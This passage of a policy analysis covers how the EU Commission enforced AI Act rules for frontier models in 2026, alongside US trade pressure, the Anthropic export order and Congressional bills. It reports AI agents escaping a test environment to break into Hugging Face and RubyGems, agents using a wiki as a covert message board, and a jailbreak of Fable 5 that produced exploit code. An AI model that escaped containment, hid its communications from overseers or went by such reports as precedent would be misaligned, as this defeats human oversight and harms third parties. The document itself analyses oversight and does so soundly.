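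If the answers don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint outside experts to do it. It can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its advisory panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the access it can demand, including source code, model weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing.

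These evaluations could be much more independent than the outside tests in the Code of Practice, where the developer finds its own evaluators. When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the company or another developer in at least the previous twelve months. That may make recruitment difficult, since there are few qualified testers and developers are their obvious clients.

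Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to meet a duty it has neglected, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. It normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm to health or safety, it can temporarily keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. These orders apply only to the EU market, so the company could keep selling the same model elsewhere.

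Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it shows that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

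### How much a fine would hurt

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. Four quarters at that level would total $68 billion, 3% of which is $2.04 billion.

The maximum fine is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, which in EU competition cases means the last full year before the decision. The date of the decision therefore matters a great deal for a company growing this quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $5.6 billion, and the maximum fine would be $168 million, about a twelfth of the earlier figure.

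A developer would compare the fine with the cost of complying, and for a frontier developer the largest cost may be the sales lost by releasing a model later. Suppose that during a delay the company loses 10% of its sales in the affected market to rivals with newer models. Suppose also that the EU provides 15% of its sales, the lowest share of the world AI market that Siegmann and Anderljung considered likely in 2022.

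| | Delay everywhere | Delay in the EU only |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost per month | $567 million | $85 million |
| Delay that costs as much as the largest fine | 3.6 months | 24 months |
| Delay that costs as much as a one-in-ten chance of that fine | 11 days | 2.4 months |

The last row is probably closest to how a company would think, since it can't know whether the Commission will catch a violation or impose the maximum fine. Under these invented assumptions, the threat of a fine would make a developer delay a European launch by two months, but not a worldwide launch by two weeks. Fines therefore encourage compliance within the EU more than they strengthen the Brussels effect.

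The table somewhat understates the fine, because a fine reduces profit by its full amount, while a company that loses sales also saves some computing costs. If only half of the lost revenue would have been profit, the delays in the last two rows would double.

The Commission's power to order a withdrawal from the EU market is a bigger threat. Under the same assumptions, the company sells $10.2 billion a year in the EU, so after about ten and a half weeks its lost sales would exceed the largest fine. But a withdrawal would also hurt European customers, which makes the Commission less likely to order one.

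The Commission also has to be able to collect its fines. A developer from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market, which gives officials a point of contact. EU countries have to enforce the Commission's fines against assets on their territory, but American and Chinese courts don't, so a fine has little effect on a company with no property or customers in Europe.

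### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents foreign developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative before the requests.

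Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions.

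Not every developer received a request. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. In September, the Commission would not say whether it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, both companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission had been discussing the incidents with both companies since July.

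The Commission's tone hardened in September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers this the first time the Commission publicly linked a possible recall to specific incidents.

In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The AI Office had sent both companies formal requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies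 had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

| Article | Power | Publicly announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request information | Requests from 24 August, with later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access | None |
| 93 | Order corrective measures, withdrawal or recall | None |
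| 101 | Fine the developer | None |

Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, so the empty rows don't prove that the Commission is unwilling to use them. The threat of compulsion may also have persuaded developers to cooperate without the Commission formally using its powers. In the spring, EU institutions were struggling to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. IAPP reported that Regnier said then that the Commission would, if needed, make sure it got access once its powers began. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before August, so the new powers can't explain all of this.

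### Forty people and the companies' word

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower number for the evaluation unit.

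The office therefore has roughly one safety specialist for each of the 33 or so models that were over the EU's compute threshold in July 2025. Each specialist may have to read a framework and a model report, follow up on incidents and judge whether a company's tests for weapons risks were good enough.

Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger AI oversight, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit, though the two figures may not count exactly the same jobs. The Commission was expanding the AI Office when enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026). It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and can hire outside experts for evaluations.

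Even with more staff, the office would still depend on what developers tell it. A developer estimates its own training compute, runs or commissions most of the tests, and initially decides whether an event was serious enough to report. Outsiders have trouble checking even the compute, and have overestimated Anthropic's, for example.

Incidents are even harder to check. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when it arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The same week, outside researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software distribution service.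 The Commission's expert panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

The law gives developers some reason to be honest. The Commission can fine them for misleading it, even if they broke no other rule, and it says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. But the Commission can punish a false answer only if someone notices that it is false.

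New complaint channels could help with that. A hospital software firm in Lyon, for example, can now complain to the Commission if it thinks the developer of the model it uses has broken the rules, under a procedure described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A separate tool lets people who work with a developer report violations confidentially, though EU law probably wouldn't protect people in the United States from retaliation.

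### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI published an account of the incident and reported it to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026).

The break-in looks like the kind of event that rules on systemic risk should cover. Loss of control and cyberattacks are two of the Code's four main risks, and OpenAI has signed the Code. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

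The AI Act is hard to apply to the escape because it happened during a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market. The drafters wanted to leave laboratories free to experiment, and a market law naturally starts to apply when someone offers a product for sale. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks the drafters never anticipated agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

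A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison with an escaped virus explains why Europeans would want the law to cover unreleased models, but it doesn't show that the law covers them. An escaped virus can make people ill whether or not anyone meant to sell it, whereas the exclusion in the AI Act depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market. The Act's wording does give the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of systemic-risk models. The word "development" would have little purpose if the duty began only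 at release. The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can also arise long before release, so the Act can't exclude everything that happens before a sale.

Opposing lawyers can answer that these duties fall on "providers", which the Act defines as those who both develop a model and place it on the market. On that reading, "development" in Article 55 covers how a company built a model that it later sold, and the duty does not cover a model that the company only uses internally. The text supports both readings, and no court has ruled.

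Herbosch and Bastians argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Even on the Commission's reading of the Act, much would remain outside its enforcement.

| Situation | Can the Commission enforce the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| A model on sale in the EU causes serious harm there | Yes |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test and affects the EU market | Yes, according to the Commission official; no, according to Scannell |
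| An unreleased model escapes and affects only other countries | Not on the grounds the official gave |
| A developer runs a careless test, but nothing escapes | The official said the Commission would not |

The last row matters most for prevention, because a developer has less legal reason to build a secure test environment if the Commission can act only after an escape. It is also the case where EU rules would spread most easily if they did apply, because a secure test environment protects companies in Toronto as well as in Paris.

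The Code of Practice covers more of this early work than the disputed exclusion implies. Its rules on safety frameworks, security and incident reports apply before release. Signatories also promise to run lighter tests at chosen points during development and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable.

But the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the Act, not the Code itself. If a court decided that the Act excludes internal testing, these promises would remain, but the Commission could not directly punish a company for breaking them during that testing.

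The Commission could still investigate an internal test indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell systemic-risk models in the EU, and the Commission can ask whether they protect and monitor those models properly. An escape from a test is good evidence about a company's overall security. The October requests covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, and the November questions covered what each company had changed since the incidents. A company could refuse to discuss an internal test, but it would still have to explain the security of the products it sells. This approach works much less well against a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

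### The critics and the Commission's answer

Few legislators who have spoken publicly think the Commission has done too much. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is a little unfair to OpenAI, which also notified the AI Office, but in both cases the EU depended on the company to come forward.

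Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's working methods were too slow for such a fast-moving technology. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Voss also criticised the neglect of liability law, and that other members of parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act. Liability would partly avoid the argument about testing if legislators let victims sue for damage whether or not the developer had placed the model on the market.

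An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 made the most detailed demands. The organisations Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises it, they ask the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger steps where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

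The demand for verification is the more persuasive of the two. A court might overturn a fine imposed soon after the first requests, particularly if it concerned an internal test. An evaluation under Article 92 carries less legal risk if the model is already on sale, and it would give the Commission evidence that no developer had selected. It would also show whether an office with about 40 safety specialists can carry out such evaluations.

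The Commission says that enforcement has begun and the existing law is good enough. Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and Virkkunen said in October that Europe's rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The Commission's preference for talks is also defensible, since a developer that expects a fair hearing may disclose more than one preparing for a lawsuit. But the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, so talks alone had already failed to produce what it needed.

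Virkkunen's claim about the law holds for agents that customers can buy in the EU. For agents that escape from a laboratory, it depends on a reading of the Act that at least one experienced lawyer rejects and no court has tested. A court will probably consider that reading only if a developer refuses a Commission order, and a developer that wants to keep selling in Europe may prefer to answer the Commission's questions even if its lawyers object.

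## Do US pressure and European delays weaken the effect?

Bradford's theory mostly assumes that the EU is free to keep its rules and that foreign companies are free to sell in Europe. Neither was certain in 2026. The US government threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and in June it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models for eighteen days. The EU meanwhile postponed a large part of the AI Act. The duties for general-purpose models did not change, but the US government has begun to influence the same developers directly, and it can act faster than the EU.

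### Tariffs over digital rules

A tariff threat puts pressure on the regulator without changing the developer's own costs. Suppose the Commission fines an American AI company €500 million, and the US responds with tariffs that cost German carmakers €3 billion. The carmakers have broken no AI rule, but they will complain to the German government, which will complain to the Commission.

The US has made several threats of this kind. According to TechInformed, the US Trade Representative's office warned of "fees or restrictions on foreign services" in December 2025, after the EU fined X and Google. The office named European companies that do business in America, including Mistral, the French AI developer that signed the whole Code of Practice. The Commission replied that its rules apply equally to all companies. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning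 DSTs*, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services.

The dispute grew in July, when American lawmakers asked Trump to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. The next day Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US retaliate against foreign practices that it considers unreasonable and harmful to American commerce.

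In November the US proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners, including the EU (listed in Stan, 2026). But the findings behind the tariffs, which USTR (2026) published the same day, concern excess manufacturing capacity, so the tariffs are not a punishment for digital rules.

These threats were mainly about competition law, platform rules and taxes. One possible reason they have not targeted the AI Act so far is that the Commission has not fined anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A first large fine on an American developer could prompt similar threats over the Act.

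The administration's objections to AI regulation go beyond trade. CSIS describes a consistent policy of removing rules that might slow American developers, including a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The EU has also failed to persuade Trump to support a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk.

### Does the Act single out American companies?

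The most developed American case against the AI Act comes from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that the Act mainly burdens American companies and helps China. Of 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the EU's compute threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03%.

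Nagrath also objects that the EU calculates fines from a company's worldwide turnover, including businesses that have nothing to do with AI. This objection is fair for a company with many other products. The highest rate Nagrath mentions, 7%, is for banned practices, and developers of general-purpose models face at most 3%. But 3% of Microsoft's $281.7 billion turnover in its 2025 financial year is about $8.5 billion, almost two-thirds of the $13 billion a year that Microsoft then expected from its AI business.

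The claim about unequal burdens is weaker. Mistral has to meet the same duties as OpenAI for models in the same tier. American companies carry most of the burden because they have most of the customers, and they also collect most of the revenue. Nagrath's figures measure market shares and possible fines, which are poor evidence of what compliance actually costs. That cost may be modest for developers that already had safety frameworks and tested their models.

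The argument about China is stronger outside Europe. If an American developer applies a restrictive European rule everywhere, it may lose customers in Brazil or Indonesia to a Chinese rival that doesn't. That is a reason to follow the rule only in Europe, so Chinese competition may limit the Brussels effect even if no American company leaves the EU because of it.

### What the EU has conceded

The EU has made no public concession to the US on general-purpose models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on schedule on 2 August 2026, nine days after Trump announced the trade investigation, and sent its first formal requests to developers later that month.

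By early December, the Commission had only asked for information. Fear of US tariffs could be one reason, but its powers were new and its staff small, which would also explain a slow start. Nothing published shows which explanation is right.

American pressure may do more damage in countries that might copy the EU. ITIF (2026) noted in March that South Korea's recent trade and investment deal with the US commits it not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy. That promise doesn't forbid an AI law that treats all companies alike, but it gives American companies another argument when they lobby against a strict one. The AI Act offers South Korea no trade benefit to offset that pressure.

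### The June export order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyberdefence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either version.

A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. The researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do the same and that the technique exposed none of Mythos's special hacking abilities. A Commerce official later told Congress that the department had acted on its own assessment of the risk.

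The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the letter covered foreigners from all countries. The other was a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

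Both grounds are open to challenge, because it is unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. American law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology itself. A Fable user in Madrid gets answers from the model but never sees its weights or source code. The department has also said that potential access to a technology alone isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

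The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with software, where engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished product, yet the rules don't count giving a foreigner that product as this kind of export. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, also arguing that access to a model is not an export.

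The restrictions ended before the legal question was settled. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. S&P Global (2026) called the reversal partial, whereas Anthropic says the government lifted the controls. The accounts may differ because Mythos went back to American organisations first, while Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, so access was no longer limited to Americans.

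The US government still has the power it used. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He was referring to developers that don't follow a June presidential order, which asks them to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to do so after watching a competitor lose its best product overnight.

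### A worldwide effect made in Washington

Europeans lost both models for almost three weeks, but so did Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable them for every customer to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since an internet address can show where customers are but not their citizenship. Because the order was hard to apply to some customers and not others, a restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. The American rule spread through the same difficulty of separating customers that Bradford uses to explain the spread of EU rules.

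The order also led Anthropic to add a new safeguard before the model returned. Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also causes more harmless coding requests to be refused, including requests from programmers in Europe, because of a concern raised in Washington. The US government had changed a frontier model's safeguards worldwide in eighteen days, which the AI Office is not yet known to have done.

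The Commission's response showed how little control it had. It said such measures should not discriminate against partners and that it was studying the consequences for European users, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). It also called the order another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological independence. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described Europe as an economic opportunity and a reliable partner rather than a security risk (News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)).

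### Who controls access to the European market?

The EU's strongest threat to a developer is removal from the European market. That threat loses some of its force if the developer's own government can also keep the model out of Europe. The Commission would find it awkward to order the withdrawal of a model whose absence it had complained about in June. European customers who had already gone without the model once might also press the Commission not to withdraw it.

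A direct conflict between the two governments would be worse for the EU. The Commission can demand a model's weights when evaluating it. Under American export law, giving foreigners the weights is much more likely to count as releasing technology than letting them use a chatbot. If Washington put an Anthropic model under export controls, the company might need an American licence before letting European evaluators examine the weights. A developer with its head office, staff and data centres in the US would probably obey Washington and dispute the Commission's demand.

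But an occasional interruption doesn't remove the commercial reason to follow EU rules. In the earlier cost model, a hypothetical company earned €2 billion a year in Europe before paying for compliance. Applying the evaluation duty worldwide was better than leaving Europe as long as those earnings stayed above €150 million. If Washington stopped all European sales for eighteen days each year, the company would lose about €99 million, or 5% of those earnings. Leaving would become the better choice only if sales stopped for about eleven months a year. The real interruption was milder because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale.

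Developers also behave as if they want European revenue. Anthropic reopened Fable to users everywhere as soon as it could, rather than starting with Americans. American companies hold most of the European chatbot market, so they have a large share to lose.

The argument for EU influence is weakest if the US government permanently keeps the most capable models in the US. A developer that can't sell a model in Europe has no European sales to protect, and it may have no duties under the AI Act for that model. Mythos's return, to American organisations first, suggests how this could happen. But when two versions share one underlying model, as Mythos and Fable do, a developer that sells the restricted version in Europe still has a European reason to test that model and protect its weights. The EU would lose that influence only if the American version were a separate model.

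### What Europe postponed

The EU itself retreated in July 2026 with an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. The law gave companies more time to meet the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
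| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change |

American companies gain from the delay because, as Nagrath points out, they supply much of the high-risk AI used in European healthcare and policing. But their gain doesn't show that American pressure caused the delay. The standards and guidance that companies needed were late, and European businesses wanted more time too.

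The delay clearly holds back the de facto effect for high-risk systems. Until December 2027, a company that sells hiring software has no binding EU high-risk requirements that it could extend to its customers in Canada. The delay changes little directly for frontier developers, although they may conclude that the EU will also postpone their duties if they complain enough.

The European delay's effect on other governments is less obvious. South Korea and Vietnam didn't wait for the EU. South Korea's rules for sensitive uses took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the European rules that helped to inspire them. A country with a draft AI law could reasonably hesitate to adopt rules that the EU isn't ready to apply. Brazil did stall, but copyright and the elections explain that better than the European timetable does.

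The delay could make the rules easier to copy if the EU uses the time well. In November the Commission published a draft template for assessing how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. According to Uuk, it is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and plans to turn the final version into an automated tool. South Korea's ministry has already promised to make its own guideline compatible with the template. A small country can adopt a working form much more easily than a paragraph of EU law. The postponement has probably hurt the EU's prestige somewhat without losing it many imitators, but the EU would find it harder to explain a second one as preparation.

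### Frontier bills in Congress

While the White House was resisting regulation, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes duties that closely resemble California's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of their model weights and the risks of using models internally, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

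The draft would override state laws on developing AI models for three years. Trahan's office says it would turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones, and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, who leads an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft turns a minimum standard into a maximum. The draft would also override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Americans would then have to rely more on the summaries required by EU law to find out what a model was trained on.

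Senate negotiators were considering stronger rules in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in court. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were working on the bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text or agreed on who should run the safety tests.

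A power to block releases would go further than the Code of Practice, which lets a developer release a model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. It could protect Europeans better than European law does, because a model that Washington stopped before launch would not go on sale anywhere. But American officials would choose which dangers justified a block. Cruz has stressed biological and nuclear threats, so a model good at manipulating European voters might pass.

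The November midterm elections improved the prospects for such laws. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voter surveys suggested that concern about AI and data centres was part of the reason, according to the Financial Times report. They still can't legislate alone, because Trump can veto a bill and passing it over his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. A bipartisan bill that also overrides state laws, as the White House wants, therefore has a better chance than a strict Democratic one.

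### Would a federal law replace EU influence?

A US federal law would largely replace the Brussels effect for the duties that American and European rules share. If Congress required safety frameworks, tests for weapons risks and protection of model weights, federal law would become the main reason American developers did these things worldwide, because they can leave the European market but can hardly leave their own country. Repealing the EU's version would then change little outside Europe. The world would be closer to a common standard, but less of that would be due to the EU.

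EU influence would last longest where federal law required less than the EU does. The House draft defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, much as California does, so a law based on it would not duplicate the Code's duties on manipulation and stolen weights.

A federal law could also make the EU's rules harder to attack, since the White House would find it hard to call a safety framework a discriminatory burden if Congress required one too. In return, the US might ask the EU to accept compliance with the American law as sufficient. The AI Act leaves some room for this because following the Code is not the only way to comply. The AI Office could accept an American test report for weapons risks and still ask its own questions about manipulation. If it accepted the American report for everything, the duties found only in EU law would have no practical effect.

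The EU is also trying to reach an international agreement. After the midterms, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw the new Congress as an opening for talks on worldwide AI rules but did not expect quick results, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. Virkkunen said the EU was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders. The November open letter to EU leaders asked them to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

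A negotiated agreement would not be a Brussels effect, but it could cover tests in a Californian laboratory of a model not yet on sale in Europe, which the EU's market power is poorly suited to regulating. An agreement depends less on Congress than the midterm results might suggest, since the president conducts American diplomacy and Trump's term runs until January 2029.
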